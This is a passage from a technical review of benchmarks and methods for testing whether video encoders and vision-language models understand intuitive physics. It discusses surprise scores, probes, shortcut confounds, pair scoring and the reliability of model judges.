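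The figures for single encoders are a safer guide than the much higher figures for the four encoders together, 98.3% and 93.3%. Internò and colleagues describe the combination as following whichever encoder is most confident, but the results look more like those of a rule that counts a pair as solved if any of the four gets it right. Under that rule, four coin flips would score 93.75%. On 18 further pairs from neuroscience experiments, the separate encoders were right 57% of the time, a majority vote got 10 pairs right, and the combination got all 18.

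The encoder signal rose when one object went behind a screen and two came out, but when two went in and only one came out, it was lower than in the possible version. The signal followed the number of visible objects, so it would mark the first event as impossible and miss the second. GEOPHYS also gives the same result for a clip played backwards, so it can't distinguish a glass that shatters from one that reassembles itself.

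Surprise can be useful even if it doesn't reflect knowledge of physics. Internò and colleagues had a generator, MAGI-1, produce 16 continuations of each of 198 filmed scenes from the benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, then kept the one with the best plausibility score. Choosing by V-JEPA 2's surprise raised the benchmark score from 50.0 to 62.3, and choosing by GEOPHYS raised it to 64.5. Always choosing the best continuation would have given 72.9. Part of the improvement may come from favoring clips with less movement, since movement fell as the scores rose.

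### Whether the surprise is in the right place

Most surprise scores average over the whole picture. A model could get a pair right because of errors in the background, or get it wrong because the background drowns out a correct reaction to the object. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, check for this by marking where and when each violation becomes visible. They find the first frame in which the relevant object differs between the two clips, then mark every patch of the picture where its outlines differ. For each pair, they calculate

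*S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible)

where *E* is the average prediction error. A positive *S* counts as correct. The global score uses every patch, while the localised score uses only the marked patches during the violation.

In one pair, the localised score was 0.069 and the global score was −0.017, so averaging over the picture hid a correct reaction. In another, the global score was slightly positive (0.0007) but the localised score was −0.032, so the model got this pair right globally only because of errors elsewhere in the picture.

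Xu and Cai compared the two scores on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a set of simulated scenes. The model was a V-JEPA at an early stage of training on video from cameras worn by infants and young children.

| | Global score correct | Global score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Localised score correct | 47 pairs | 24 pairs |
| Localised score wrong | 19 pairs | 60 pairs |

The scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. But this model was right on only 44% of pairs globally and 47% locally, so the disagreement is weak evidence about models that can do the task. The scores agreed on about 89% of pairs both at the end of training and before it began, when the model had learned nothing, so high agreement isn't evidence of knowledge either.

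Comparing the finished models is more informative. On continuity, a V-JEPA trained on another set of children's head-camera videos scored about 80% globally but only 54% locally, so its apparent success came mostly from outside the marked patches. The much larger original V-JEPA scored higher locally (about 73%) than globally (about 68%). It and V-JEPA 2 also kept fairly high local scores for objects that should stay unchanged. On inertia, all four models scored below 50% by either measure.

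Global scores for the large V-JEPA models therefore mostly hold up under the localised test, while a small model's good global score may not. This finding covers only Physical Concepts and the original IntPhys. A model that shows surprise in the right place could still be using the rendering shortcut in IntPhys, since the cue could be on the object itself.

Errors outside the marked patches may also be relevant. The two clips are identical before the violation and ideally differ afterwards only in the object. V-JEPA's encoder combines information from the whole picture, so a missing ball can change its representation of the wall behind. A model that gets a pair right because of its errors on the wall may still be reacting to the ball, though that reaction is harder to interpret.

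The localised score can also mislead, because an empty patch is easier to predict than a moving object. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models made larger errors at the marked patches in the possible clip than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this is because an object moves there only in the possible clip. Researchers could check this by reporting separate scores for objects that wrongly appear and objects that wrongly vanish. A model that predicts that objects persist should make larger errors on the impossible clip in both cases, whereas one that just predicts moving objects less accurately would do so only when an object wrongly appears.

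## Asking vision-language models whether an event is possible

A VLM's written answer about whether an event could happen is easier to understand than a surprise score. But a wrong answer has more possible causes, because the clip passes through several stages before the model responds.

### From clip to answer

Take a ten-second simulated clip in which a ball rolls into a wall and bounces off at an impossible angle. A typical open VLM processes it in five steps, and each can lose the information that matters:

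1. **Frame sampling:** A program picks a few frames and discards the rest. At one frame per second, it keeps 10 of the 500 frames in a clip rendered at 50 frames per second.
2. **Visual encoder:** The encoder turns each patch of a frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Many encoders learned by matching pictures to captions. Captions seldom mention angles, so the embedding may record a ball and a wall but not exactly where the ball is.
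3. **Projection:** A small network converts the embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words, which can blur them further.
4. **Language model:** The language model processes the converted embeddings together with the question. Its prior, that balls bounce normally, can outweigh what the frames show.
5. **Text answer:** A scoring program looks for "yes" or "no" and may count any other reply as wrong.

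The first loss is easy to calculate. If something is visible for τ seconds and the program samples *r* frames per second at regular intervals, the chance that at least one frame catches it is

*P*(caught) = min(1, *r*τ)

A bounce that lasts a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a frame when the video is sampled at one frame per second, and an 80% chance at four. The model could still work out the angle from the ball's path before and after the bounce, but only with at least two frames on each side. If the ball crosses the scene in two seconds, sampling at one frame per second doesn't provide those four frames.

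### Testing sight before physics

*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2024) divides its benchmark into two levels so that errors in perception are not mistaken for errors in understanding physics. Level 1 questions cover the shape, colour, position, order and movement of simple objects on a table. Level 2 has 16 tests of intuitive physics, each with 128 possible and 128 impossible clips. Its questions specify what to look at, such as the path of the ball, and ask whether it is plausible "given how objects behave on earth".

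The seven models tested are now outdated. On open-ended questions, the best scores were 93.2% for colour and 87.2% for shape, but only 26.6% for the direction a ball was rolling, where guessing would give 25%. On Level 2, every model scored at or below chance, while people scored about 80%. By the benchmark's own logic, the Level 2 failures reveal little about the models' grasp of physics, since a model that can't identify a ball's direction can't judge how it bounces.

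Jassim and colleagues ran a more informative control without video, in which they described the Level 2 events in words and asked the same question. GPT-4 got 75.0% right, but three versions of Video-LLaMA, the only models in the study that accept text alone, scored between 49.8% and 53.7%. Video-LLaMA therefore failed even when it didn't have to interpret video. It may have lacked the necessary knowledge of physics or been too weak a language model to handle the question.

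In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) repeated the test on newer models. On four of the Level 1 tests, the largest version of Qwen 2.5 VL averaged 99.7% when they scored its most probable answer. It could now identify which way the ball rolled, with a score of 99.4% on direction, but that score fell to 41.7% when they first asked it to describe the video.

Scores on physics had hardly improved. On Level 2, the largest versions of Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 scored just over 53%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 53.7%. The open models reached at most about 52% on IntPhys 2. These results are better evidence than those from 2024 that the models lack knowledge of physics, because at least one model had passed the test of visual perception.

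Despite these averages, InternVL 2.5 scored 97.7% on one scene about support, in which the impossible clip leaves an object hanging in mid-air. That violation stays on screen, so any late frame shows it. Ballout and colleagues sampled one frame per second, which could easily miss a shorter violation. Frame sampling could therefore explain why the model did better on this scene than on average, but one scene isn't enough to establish that.

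### What a probe can and cannot prove

Ballout and colleagues also looked for the point at which the information gets lost, using probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal embeddings while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a clip with embedding *h*, it calculates

*P*(impossible) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The weights *w* and the offset *b* are learned from labelled clips, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new clips, a flat boundary in the embedding space separates possible clips from impossible ones. The probe should be simple, because a powerful one might learn the distinction itself. Ballout and colleagues call their probe linear, but they used a small neural network with a hidden layer of 512 units, which can find more complicated boundaries.

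The probes used embeddings from the vision encoder, before and after projection, and from the last layer of the language model. On GRASP's Level 2, probes on the vision encoder reached 85.0% for InternVL 2.5, 80.2% for LLaVA-OneVision and 70.8% for Qwen 2.5 VL, each at the best of three model sizes. In all nine models, the probe did better on the vision encoder than on the language model, even when the prompt explained what counts as a violation. Projection usually lowered the score. On IntPhys 2, every probe performed at chance.

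Ballout and colleagues conclude that the encoders capture physical plausibility and that the language models fail to use it. The first claim is too strong. InternVL 2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision encode each frame separately, and the researchers averaged the embeddings over the whole clip. This average doesn't depend on frame order, so the probe can't have used the order of events. It must have learned that impossible clips contain different images, such as a ball in mid-air. As with *GEOPHYS*, recognizing such images takes no knowledge of dynamics.

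The gap between 85% and 53% also overstates how much information the language model fails to use. The probe was trained on about 3,300 labelled clips, apparently of the same 16 scenes used to test it, whereas the VLM had no such training. Training the probe on 15 scenes and testing it on the sixteenth would show whether it had learned anything as general as plausibility. The probe's failure on IntPhys 2 doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it had only about 800 varied clips to learn from and the averaging may have removed the information it needed.

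Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) did this with pictures of familiar things that have the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Models that gave the usual number had paid less attention to those parts. When the researchers amplified that attention, the models gave the usual number less often. The evidence was therefore available to the language model and could affect its answer.

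### Whether seeing well helps with predicting

If a VLM used what it sees to predict what happens next, it should predict better on clips it sees correctly. *Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Bagdonaviciute and Vineet, 2025) checked this on simulated scenes from Physion and Physion++. A typical clip stops while a red cone is rolling towards a wall, and the model must predict whether the cone will reach a yellow mat on the other side. Each clip also comes with five true/false questions. Three test perception, such as whether the wall has a hole, and two test physics, such as which way the cone will move.

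GPT-4o predicted the outcome correctly in 54.7% of clips and OpenAI's o1 in 51.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When models got all three perception questions right, their prediction accuracy was between 2.5 points lower and 3.4 points higher than on the other clips, a difference within the range of chance for all six models. Getting both physics questions right was clearly linked to correct predictions for two models. When o1 got both right, it predicted the outcome correctly in 60.1% of clips, compared with 48.6% otherwise, and VideoLLaVA did so in 58.0%, compared with 49.2%.

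Bagdonaviciute and Vineet's data can't support their conclusion that the models treat perception and physics as separate skills and don't combine them, because most of the models could barely do the task. If a model guesses the outcome, how well it perceives the clip can't predict when it will be right. The four small open models got both physics questions right in only 13% to 26% of clips. Guessing would give 25%, so most of their passes were probably luck.

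The clear links are also ambiguous. One physics question is whether the hole in the wall prevented the cone from reaching the mat, which is close to asking for the outcome itself. A model that answered the two questions consistently would show a link even if it didn't understand the physics.

A similar analysis used 100 videos from CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, with questions about what would have happened if an object had been absent. Each model answered all of these questions correctly for only 9 to 21 videos. GPT-4o was slightly worse at predicting what would happen next in the videos where it got all of these questions right (37.5%) than in those where it got them all wrong (42.9%), but the first figure is based on only 16 videos.

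### When expectation overrides the picture

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images to test how much a VLM's prior affects its answers. They added a leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked a neutral question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" A five-legged puma violates anatomy rather than mechanics, but as with a physically impossible event, the model's answer can follow either the image or its prior.

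Five commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what prior knowledge would suggest. Accuracy on questions about legs was 2.12%. Removing the background raised the overall average to 38.14%, so part of the problem was that the background helped the models recognise the subject. Image generators had a similar problem. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi logo with five rings, it often drew the usual four.

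Expectation can't explain all of these errors. The models also scored only 22.44% on grids of dots or tally marks that the researchers invented, where one cell broke the pattern. No model could have remembered those grids from training, although the surrounding cells did suggest an answer. A linear probe on vision encoders counted legs correctly 95.26% of the time, which suggests that encoders can supply the right number. But those encoders must belong to other systems, because outsiders can't probe commercial models.

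Alzahrani and colleagues made counting easier by mostly using small numbers. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered images. In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number. They had more trouble noticing a missing part than an extra one, giving the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when a part was missing and 22% to 36% when one had been added. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

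*From Priors to Perception* applies the same idea to video. Its benchmark, PriorPair, has 828 matched pairs of short clips, including 168 for testing. In most pairs, one clip is ordinary and the other shows something that breaks a physical law, such as a campfire burning underwater. In the rest, both clips are possible but one has an unexpected outcome, such as a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them. For these pairs, the question is whether the expected event happened.

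A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both clips correctly, so answering "possible" every time scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 30.95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.74%. Gemini's scores imply that it got about 33% of the pairs with an impossible clip right and about 32% of those with an unexpected clip, so the impossible clips were no harder for it. This is more consistent with a prior about familiar events than with one about physical law. The comparison is rough, though, because the two kinds of pair involve different questions.

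*From Priors to Perception* also reports training two small open models on the other 660 pairs to describe what happens, explain it and only then give a verdict. InternVL 2.5's score rose from 13.10% to 45.83%, and VideoLLaMA3's from 13.69% to 41.67%. Both kinds of pair contributed. Training InternVL only on pairs with an impossible clip raised its score on that kind from about 6% to 26%, but lowered its score on unexpected events from about 37% to 29%. Training on both kinds raised these scores to 41% and 61%, respectively.

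Some of the improvement doesn't come from seeing the violation. The researchers had a language model check whether each description matched the video. After training, InternVL correctly judged 56 of the 127 impossible test clips, but the published percentages imply that it described the event wrongly in 22 of them. The model may have reacted to signs of editing, or become more likely to answer "impossible" in general.

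The results on IntPhys 2 point to the second explanation. Before training, InternVL labeled 7% of the possible clips and 7% of the impossible clips as impossible. After training, those figures rose to 55% and 57%. Its overall accuracy was 51.09%, and VideoLLaMA3's was 52.27%, neither clearly above chance. Training mainly made the model answer "impossible" more often, though the researchers describe the result as transfer to a new benchmark.

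### Measuring a clip or remembering a number

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, ask for numbers instead of verdicts. Each question gives the model a video and one true measurement, such as the length of a car, and asks for another, such as its speed. The measurement fixes the scale γ of the picture, in metres per pixel:

γ = real length / length in pixels

real speed = γ × speed in pixels per second

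Suppose a car is 4 metres long, spans 200 pixels and moves at 500 pixels per second. Then γ is 0.02 metres per pixel, and the car's speed is 10 metres per second. Answers earn partial credit based on their relative error. ChatGPT-5.1 averaged 53.1 out of 100 on the full benchmark, close to the 55.6 scored by people who estimated by eye.

The researchers then removed the video for some questions and gave a false measurement for others:

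| Model | Video and true measurement | True measurement, no video | Video and false measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters) | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Without the video, most of these models kept at least 70% of their score, and ChatGPT-5 did better. Nothing can be measured without the video, so much of the apparent measurement must come from knowledge of how fast cars and billiard balls usually go. The video still added 13 to 17 points for the three strongest models, so it did affect their answers.

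The column with false measurements is harder to interpret. If the prompt claims that the car is 5,670 metres long, the consistent answer is a speed of 14,175 metres per second. A model that measures and multiplies would have the same relative error as before, so its score shouldn't fall. Li and colleagues report that the answers instead stayed close to typical real values. But they also describe ChatGPT-5.1 using the 5,670-metre length consistently in its calculation, and they call the result an extreme error, although it follows from the prompt. If the benchmark scored answers against the car's true speed, a low score would be a sign that the model had used the false measurement.

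For falling objects, ChatGPT-5.1 often gave an acceleration close to Earth's gravity even when the video implied a different value. Models did the same in *InfiniteWorld*.

### The frontier models of late 2026

Most of these scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models in *CounterCount*'s results are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both tested with reasoning turned off. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on ordinary images (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points across four open models tested both ways. The bias toward familiar answers was therefore still present in 2026, though reasoning may help the strongest models more.

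For the frontier models of autumn 2026, the closest evidence comes from a different benchmark. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, use real and AI-generated videos to test perception, reasoning and judgements of plausibility separately. Their results include two pairs of older and newer models from the same company:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
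| Spatial perception | 85.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Putting shuffled frames in order | 41.3% | 82.7% | 52.0% | 90.7% |
| Naming the physical mechanism | 56.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| Saying what would make an impossible event possible | 71.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| Predicting what happens next | 48.1% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| Saying what would happen if a condition changed | 33.6% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 49.6% |
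| Choosing the more plausible of two videos | 51.0% | 54.0% | 38.0% | 57.0% |

The newer models are much better than earlier ones at ordering frames and explaining what is wrong with an impossible event. They are still weak at predicting outcomes, where GPT-6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.2, and at comparing the plausibility of two videos. The comparison test includes pairs of real, equally plausible videos, and models tended to pick one anyway. The prediction and changed-condition tests have only about 120 to 135 questions each, so differences of a few points mean little.

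Results on tests of other abilities are also mixed. Gemini-4 Argon fell well short of people on IntPhys-X. In *PhySimCode* (2026), models watch a physics video and write code that reproduces it, which requires them to make the scene's rules explicit. The newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 did far better than the ten older models in the main study, and Fable 5.1 appeared to understand the physics best. But this comparison used only ten examples, which the researchers chose because they were hard.

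### What a wrong answer reveals

A wrong answer about an impossible event often starts with a wrong account of what happened. Before training, InternVL 2.5 misjudged 120 of the 127 impossible clips in PriorPair. In only six of those 120 cases did it clearly report the violation and still call the event possible. Weak basic vision is a plausible cause of the wrong descriptions. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that most models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, scored below three-year-old children on a test of simple visual skills.

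However, a wrong description doesn't prove that the model failed to see what happened. VideoLLaMA3 reported a collision in the video of the ball that misses the dominoes, but when researchers asked about a single frame, it identified the gap. The encoder had therefore passed on that information at least once. If that frame was among those the model received with the full video, neither the encoder nor frame sampling can explain the error, and the most likely cause is the model's expectation of a collision. Missing knowledge of physics doesn't explain the error either, since seeing that the ball went past doesn't require understanding collisions.

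Failures are stronger evidence of missing knowledge when a task depends less on vision. Video-LLaMA failed on written descriptions, while GPT-4 mostly succeeded, so a model's score on the written version roughly limits how much of its failure on the visual version can be attributed to perception. Prediction also depends less on vision, and GPT-6 Sol scored 81.0% on spatial perception in *PhysVista* but 46.7% on predicting what happens next. But some wrong options differ from the right one only in detail, such as whether an object stops just before a line or exactly on it. A model could understand why the object slows down and still choose the wrong option because it misjudged the speed by a few per cent.

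## Confounds in the test materials and in the scoring

A model can pass a test of intuitive physics without using any physics if the impossible clips differ from the possible ones in some other way. Suppose a test-maker films a ball rolling behind a screen and out again, then uses a video generator to make a version where the ball never comes out. The generated clip may have softer edges or a slight flicker. A model that calls every flickering clip impossible will score as well as one that keeps track of the ball.

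Nobody can film an impossible event, so many test sets risk letting a model identify the impossible clip by traces of editing or generation. In PriorPair, the set of video pairs from *From Priors to Perception*, the expected clip comes from an existing video collection, while its partner is edited or made with a generator such as Kling. Three experts checked every pair for unintended visual cues, but an encoder may pick up traces that people can't see, so a detector of edited or generated footage could in principle get every pair right.

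One control is a third clip that is edited the same way but still shows an ordinary event. For example, the test-maker could erase the ball from a few frames and paint it back in where it was. A model that labels this clip impossible is reacting to the editing. Simulated clips need checking too, since the original IntPhys contained a rendering shortcut that probably inflated scores for years.

### Real footage against generated footage

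*PhyProbe* (2026) shows how much the source of the clips can matter. It introduces an automatic scorer for physical faults and compares it with other scorers on picking the more faulty clip from each pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Real and generated, same opening image and prompt | Real and generated, unrelated scenes | Both generated, same prompt | Both generated, unrelated scenes |
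|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyProbe | 98.0% | 98.9% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 86.2% | 70.5% | 73.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 (surprise) | 33.3% | 49.0% | 46.3% | 45.5% |

PhyProbe and Gemini do much better when one clip is real than when both are generated. Some of that gap may reflect a harder task, because two generated clips can have faults of similar size. But an experiment on PhyProbe's training suggests that the scorer also distinguishes real footage from generated footage. Part of the training ties real videos to a score of 0 and clearly faulty ones to 1. Without that part, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 68.7% when a real clip was compared with an unrelated generated one, but rose from 75.2% to 79.3% when two unrelated generated clips were compared.

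The same difference can lower a score. V-JEPA 2 assigned higher surprise to the real clip in two-thirds of the pairs in the first column, possibly because real footage contains camera shake and fine detail that are hard to predict.

The obvious control is to take both clips from the same source. *PhyProbe* notes that no benchmark with reliable human ratings varies the physics while holding the scene, prompt, generator and picture quality fixed.

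### PhysicalRealismBench

A simulator can hold most of those factors fixed. *PhysicalRealismBench*, released in 2026 by the AI company Reka, has 250 matched pairs of clips, each showing one scene rendered twice. In one version, a program adds a single fault: an object vanishes, passes through another, starts moving without a cause, changes shape or hovers. Another 50 clips show an object that goes behind an obstacle and reappears normally, to identify models that report every hidden object as missing.

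Reka criticises another benchmark, Physion-Eval, in which models judge whether real and generated videos are physically realistic, because the real and generated versions share only their first frame. A model can therefore answer correctly by recognising generated footage. Reka adds that the videos in Physion-Eval average more than one fault each, which makes it hard to tell which fault a model detected. The *PhyProbe* results come from other test sets, but they suggest the worry is justified.

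For each clip in PhysicalRealismBench, a VLM says whether each of five laws holds. The 500 paired clips therefore require 2,500 answers, of which only 250 should report a violation. A model that never reports one would be right 90% of the time, so Reka uses a different measure:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

That model would have an F1 of 0. To score a hit, a model must also name the right object and range of frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.5%, the best result Reka reports. This figure may understate how often Gemini detects a fault, because a model that detects a ball vanishing but cites the wrong frames is counted as having missed it. The release also looks unfinished, because it has the placeholder "X to Y" where the range of scores across models should be.

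Reka found several ways in which the look of a clip can mislead a VLM:

- Objects resting on a plain, untextured floor seemed to float.
- When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, the model often said that it had left the scene, even if it hadn't been moving outwards.
- The model missed a move when the object stayed in its first position for many frames and in its second for only a few. This happened in 12 of 108 settings.

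Reka also printed a random number on every frame and asked the model to list the numbers. The model listed 80% to 100% of them. It listed all of them when the numbers were consecutive instead of random, or when it received the frames as separate images. It had apparently skipped some frames and filled in the missing numbers when they were predictable. A violation that lasts one frame may therefore never reach the model.

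Even when possible and impossible clips are rendered the same way, a model could score well by flagging any sudden change. IntPhys prevents this by grouping clips in sets of four, so that each movement in an impossible clip also appears in a possible one.

### How scoring by pairs works

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents MVPBench, a set of 55,000 multiple-choice items that use mostly existing footage from nine sources, including robot recordings and intuitive-physics tests. Each item is paired with another that has a very similar video, the same question and the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

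With two answer options, a guess is right half the time, so the chance of guessing a pair is

½ × ½ = ¼

A model that relies only on the wording does even worse. The question is the same for both videos, so the model gives the same answer to both and always gets one wrong. Its accuracy is 50% by question and 0% by pair.

In 2025, the best open model scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%. The 40.2% could conceal quite different abilities. If the model knew a share *k* of the pairs and guessed each answer in the rest, then

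*k* + (1 − *k*) × ¼ = 0.402

which gives *k* ≈ 0.20. If it gave one fixed answer to both videos whenever it didn't know, *k* would be the full 40%.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) applies the pair rule to encoders that produce no text. It trains a probe to label each clip as plausible or not, then converts the labels into MVPBench's answer options.

Similar-looking clips may still differ in a single frame that gives away the answer. *TimeBlind* (2026) rules this out by pairing clips that have the same static content and differ only in how things unfold over time. It has 600 such pairs, each with four combinations of video and question, for a total of 2,400. If a pair counts only when all four answers are right, guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. The best of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got 48.2% of the pairs right, compared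 with 98.2% for people.

### The habit of saying yes

Pair scoring also exposes models that label nearly everything as possible. In PriorPair, the untrained InternVL 2.5 correctly classified 98.81% of the expected clips but only 13.10% of their partners. Its pair score was 13.10%, about half of what guessing would give, although its average of 55.95% looks like a weak but real ability.

The two kinds of score limit each other. If a model is right about a share *A* of all clips, its pair score *P* must satisfy

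2*A* − 1 ≤ *P* ≤ *A*

InternVL's pair score was almost at its lower limit of 2 × 55.95 − 100 = 11.9%. A model with the same average, but with independent errors spread evenly over both kinds of clip, would have scored about 31%. A pair score close to the lower limit suggests one-sided answers.

This habit's effect on an ordinary accuracy score depends on the mix of clips. A model that always answers "possible" scores 80% on a test where 80% of the clips are possible, and 20% where 80% are impossible.

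Some models also agree with whatever the user asserts. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding* (2026) therefore includes false user claims in its tests. A tester can separate agreement from judgement by asking in half of the questions whether the event is possible and in the other half whether it is impossible.

### Questions that need no video

A question can give away its answer. "Does the glass break when it falls onto the stone floor?" invites a yes from anyone who has dropped a glass. This inflates the score if the clip shows the usual outcome and lowers it if the clip shows an unusual one. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) and the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describe controls that remove or scramble part of the input:

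| What the tester changes | What a high remaining score suggests |
|---|---|
| Removes the video or replaces it with a blank one | The wording and general knowledge are enough |
| Removes the question but keeps the answer options | One option stands out by itself |
| Shows a single frame | The answer doesn't depend on motion |
| Shuffles the frames | The answer doesn't depend on their order |

Testers can also shuffle the answer options or replace their letters with numbers. If the score then drops, the model was relying partly on the position or format of the options.

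None of these controls is enough by itself. A model may score well on blank videos and still use visual content when it is available, as the strongest models did in *QuantiPhy*. A model that scores at chance without the video may use the video badly, for instance by reacting to flicker.

Researchers have begun to apply such checks to whole fields of benchmarks. *Video-Index* (2026) counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years and audited 115 of them with "shortcut attacks", using up to 300 questions from each.

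Another control is to ask for evidence along with the answer. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) tests whether models can identify what happened, when and where in scenes that involve six kinds of physics, including gravity, fluids and collisions. A model that answers from the wording of the question cannot determine, for example, that a glass broke in the fourth second at the left of the picture. The test also includes a neutral wording of its questions to show how much the phrasing affects the results.

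### Test items seen in training

A model may have seen the clips, or the questions with their answers, during training. This raises its score without improving its understanding of physics, and outsiders can't check because companies rarely disclose their training data. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* therefore treats memorisation as something to infer from several indirect signs, such as a score that falls when the answer options are reordered.

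Keeping the answers secret is more reliable. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* does this for the held-out videos of IntPhys 2 and for 793 pairs of questions from *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025), which cover causes and likely outcomes in real-world scenes. Researchers have to submit their models' answers to get a score. In 2025, models scored about the same on the public and secret parts of IntPhys 2, so memorisation had probably not inflated the public scores by much.

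Keeping the answers secret doesn't stop a developer from labelling the clips by hand. A simulator offers better protection, because the test-maker can render new scenes for each round. Tests of video generators need fresh prompts for the same reason. Gu and colleagues published their prompts with thousands of generated clips, and a generator trained on the successful clips could reproduce them.

### Judges that share the generator's priors

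Many benchmarks use a VLM to score generated clips, and it has the weaknesses described so far. Tilak and colleagues call this circular. The judge and the generator learned from similar web data, so the judge tends to assess whether a clip seems plausible rather than whether it matches the prompt, as it should.

*From Priors to Perception* describes a clip in which dominoes fall although the ball never touches them. GPT-4o misread the clip, explaining the fall by energy that the ball had supposedly passed on. As a judge, it would have wrongly passed this clip if the prompt had asked for an ordinary collision, and wrongly failed it if the prompt had asked for dominoes that fall untouched.

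The same error therefore raises scores on ordinary prompts and lowers them on impossible ones. Suppose a generator succeeds on 60% of both kinds. Its failures on ordinary prompts show violations, and its failures on impossible prompts show normal events. A judge that mistakes 30% of violations for normal events would report

- ordinary prompts: 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 72%
- impossible prompts: 0.7 × 60% = 42%

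The judge has created a gap of 30 points, and a reader would probably attribute it to the generator's prior.

### Telling the judge that the clip is generated

Gu and colleagues noticed that VLMs explain away strange events less often when told that a clip is AI-generated. They built a two-step judge. In the first prompt, they state that the frames come from a video model and may not follow real-world physics, and ask for a description of the objects, the main event and any physical phenomena. In the second, they provide this description and ask whether the clip meets each item in the rubric.

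They compared the judge's verdicts with those of human raters using ROC-AUC, the percent chance that the judge ranks a clip that passes above one that fails, so guessing scores 50.

| Judge (OpenAI's o1) | ROC-AUC for physics |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 61.6 |
| Description step only | 65.6 |
| Notice that the clip is generated only | 73.6 |
| Both | 75.1 |

The notice accounted for most of the improvement. It could also have made the judge more likely to fail any clip, so Gu and colleagues tested the judge on clips with correct physics. It wrongly failed 17.2% of them without the notice and 18.6% with it, a small increase. Three other VLMs improved by similar amounts.

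The judge's ROC-AUC of 75.1 still leaves many errors. It receives only eight frames, and its second step works from the written description, so it can't catch a violation the description omits. Gu and colleagues also report that it favours attractive videos and gives firm verdicts on clips where people disagree. Human raters placed Sora second among the twelve generators, but the judge placed it fifth. Only a tenth of the prompts ask for violations, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well the judge recognises a requested one.

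Developers can also train a judge on human ratings, but it may then learn the habits of one group of raters. In *PhyProbe*'s comparison, the judge VideoPhy-2-AutoEval had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings on its own benchmark and 0.24 on another. VideoScore2 also did better on its own benchmark, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.20 on the other.

### Giving the judge measuring tools

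A measurement doesn't depend on what usually happens. If a prompt asks for thunder before lightning, a program can find when the thunder starts, and the judge only has to compare that time with the flash. Cui and colleagues built AV-Phys Agent on this principle. It combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with programs that measure each sound's start time, loudness, pitch, echo and stereo position. The model selects the measurements it needs for each rubric item.

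The tools raised average agreement with the human majority from 0.716 to 0.787. The gains were largest for physics that involves sound:

| What the judge assesses | Without tools | With tools | Failing every clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of the picture | 0.753 | 0.797 | about 0.63 |
| Physics of the sound | 0.616 | 0.768 | about 0.69 |
| Match between picture and sound | 0.685 | 0.768 | about 0.70 |

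The last column is a baseline, calculated from the human pass rates on the ordinary prompts, for a judge that fails every clip without watching it. Such a judge would often agree with people because most of the seven generators did badly. On both measures that involve sound, the VLM scored below this baseline without tools and about seven points above it with tools.

The judge's averages over many clips were more reliable than its verdicts on single clips. Its pass rates correlated with human pass rates at 0.890 without tools and 0.934 with them. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank generators even if it is wrong about a large share of individual clips.

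Visual tools alone raised agreement only to 0.744. They extract frames and enlarge parts of the picture, which gives the model a better view but no measurements. Reka's results suggest that tracking objects would help more, since its VLMs were much better at detecting several kinds of violation when the prompt listed each object's position in every frame.

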